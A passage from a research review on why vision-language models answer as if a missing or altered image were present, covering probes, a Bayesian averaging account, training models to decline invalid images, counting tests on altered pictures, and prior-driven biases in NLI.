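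They suggest that a model that answers as if an image were present uses hidden cues that it does not use when guessing. But the new instruction also told the model to rely on its knowledge and write down its reasons, so the mention of the missing image was not the only change. Whatever the cause, researchers who measure blind accuracy by asking for a guess may underestimate it.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that mirages have two separate causes. One is what they call textual bias, where the model answers from the question alone. The other is a spurious image, where the model forms an internal representation of something it has not seen and answers from that.

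Researchers looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, while the models were receiving images. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and normal if the model said it could not answer when the image was removed. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the network's internal activity. To stop the probe from relying on the topic, they trained it on pairs of responses to slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image.

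On the network's main internal pathway, these probes were right 72–75% of the time on VQA-RAD and 57–68% on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, where guessing would give 50%. Another kind of probe, using the difference between the activity with and without the image, reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD. That result is less impressive than it looks because the labels depend on whether the two responses resemble each other, and the difference in activity partly reflects that resemblance.

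To support the idea of two causes, Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much a question's text helps a model find the correct answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average PHI was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less likely. Because the text doesn't help there, Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come from spurious images. But a question can also strongly suggest a wrong answer, which would lower PHI without any spurious image. They present the division as a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the internal representations and checking whether the answers change.

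*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, by Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), traces mirages to the training data, which almost never include a question with a missing or unrelated image. Training therefore does not determine what a model should do in that case. They propose that the model fills the gap by averaging its answers over the images that usually accompany the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv,

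where p̂(v | q) is how likely the model considers image v for question q. They then treat this average as roughly equal to the answer for the single most likely image.

Averaging over possible images can give a very different confidence from assuming the single most likely one. Suppose that 70% of the X-rays that accompany the question "Is there a fracture?" show one, and that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 when the X-ray shows a fracture and 0.10 when it does not. Averaging gives 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.70, a justified prior that matches the share of fractures. A model that answers as if it had the most likely X-ray gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, which is overconfident by about 0.25.

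In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested open models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Without the photograph, accuracy dropped to near chance, and the models' probabilities showed little preference between "yes" and "no". This is closer to averaging over possible photographs than to answering about one vividly imagined photograph, though the test covers only simple questions.

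When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer option, six of seven models never chose it when given no image, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Two of the six did choose it for about 80% of photographs that the researchers had heavily obscured with noise, so those two were able to use the option.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models could learn to decline a question when the image was invalid. They first trained the models to match questions with their images. They then showed each training question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and taught the models to decline in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten models, mirages on the three kinds of invalid image fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Teaching refusal in general, without the altered images, did not have this effect.

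The trained models stopped producing mirages for black images, and most of their remaining mirages involved wrong images of the right kind. In four runs of one model, the training also made it decline 3.5% to 25% of questions with valid images. These results support the idea that the models lacked suitable examples, not the ability to notice that an image is useless. They don't show where the earlier answers came from, because training a model to decline suppresses an answer whether it comes from knowledge, a cue or an imagined picture.

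### Rewording the question and altering the picture

The results differ when models have no options to choose from. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions for each. Gemini based three partly on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and wrote the fourth from the image alone. Because the image stays the same, any change in accuracy must come from the question.

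All 11 models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 69.3% to 42.0%. Singla and colleagues see this as a first sign that the original wording had helped the models.

Their own test without images suggests otherwise. Six open models scored between 1% and 9% across all the questions and 5–9% on the original ones, so answering from the text alone can explain at most nine of the 40 points that Phi-4 lost. The new questions were also harder. A Claude model rated difficulty on a scale of one to five, giving the originals 2.50 and the questions written from the image 4.07. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers to the questions written from the image.

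The blind scores are much lower than those in *MIRAGE*, even though the original questions came from public benchmarks. The six models are much smaller, so they may know less and have memorised fewer questions. A judge model marked the answers, and scores so far below 25% suggest that most questions were not multiple-choice, which would rule out lucky guesses among the options and cues in their wording. A model that admitted it could see no image would also have scored zero. Blind accuracy therefore depends heavily on a benchmark's format.

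Models can also rely on a prior when they are given an image. When Lan and colleagues deleted three-quarters of the pieces into which a model divides a photograph, two models' scores on POPE fell by only about three points, and two other models' scores did not fall steadily as more pieces were deleted. The researchers also blacked out the exact shape of the object in the question. Qwen3-VL-8B still answered "yes" 94% of the time, down from 99%, but a black silhouette can reveal what the object was. When they blacked out a whole rectangle around the object, the model answered "yes" 84% of the time.

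Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a better test, because the correct answer becomes "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Since they had little preference for either answer without an image, the rest of the scene must have suggested the missing object, as a baseball field suggests a glove. A question-only baseline cannot detect this prior because it depends on the photograph.

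In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to contradict well-known facts. They added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to chessboards, then asked five models from 2025 to count. The models were 100% accurate on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones. Shown a three-legged chicken, four of them counted two legs and the fifth counted four.

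An extra leg may be hard to notice, so the low score alone does not prove that knowledge overrode the picture. Accuracy rose by 21 points when Vo and colleagues removed the background, but that could also have made the object easier to see. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture is a cleaner test because it leaves the stripes unchanged. This lowered accuracy by two to six points, so the familiar name did bias the models towards the familiar number. The prior is sound, since most chickens do have two legs, but it is a mistake to follow it when the picture shows otherwise.

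### NLI hypotheses that a model already believes

In NLI, models can also rely on knowledge from pretraining instead of the premise. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked three language models whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing them the premise. They then paired each hypothesis with an altered premise that no longer supported it. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the altered premise "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

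The models were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they already treated the hypothesis as true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so this bias cannot come from later fine-tuning on NLI examples. A manual check found that 9.6% of the altered premises still entailed their hypotheses, so a few of the apparent errors were correct answers.

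*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this effect to the hypothesis-only baseline, since the hypothesis determines the answer in both cases, but attributes this effect to pretraining and the baseline's results to dataset artefacts. McKenna and colleagues found that models use names to retrieve memorised facts. Pretraining may supply facts about George Bush, but it cannot show whether an unnamed man in an SNLI photograph was sleeping. Belief in the hypothesis is therefore a poor explanation for confident answers to SNLI fragments such as "sleeping".

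The second bias they found was that the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly affirm an entailment when the wording of the premise was rarer than that of the hypothesis. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". SNLI's workers produced the same pattern when they replaced "dog" with "animal". A language model could therefore have a bias that matches one of SNLI's artefacts without having been trained on the dataset. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* reports that fine-tuning on NLI data strengthens this bias.
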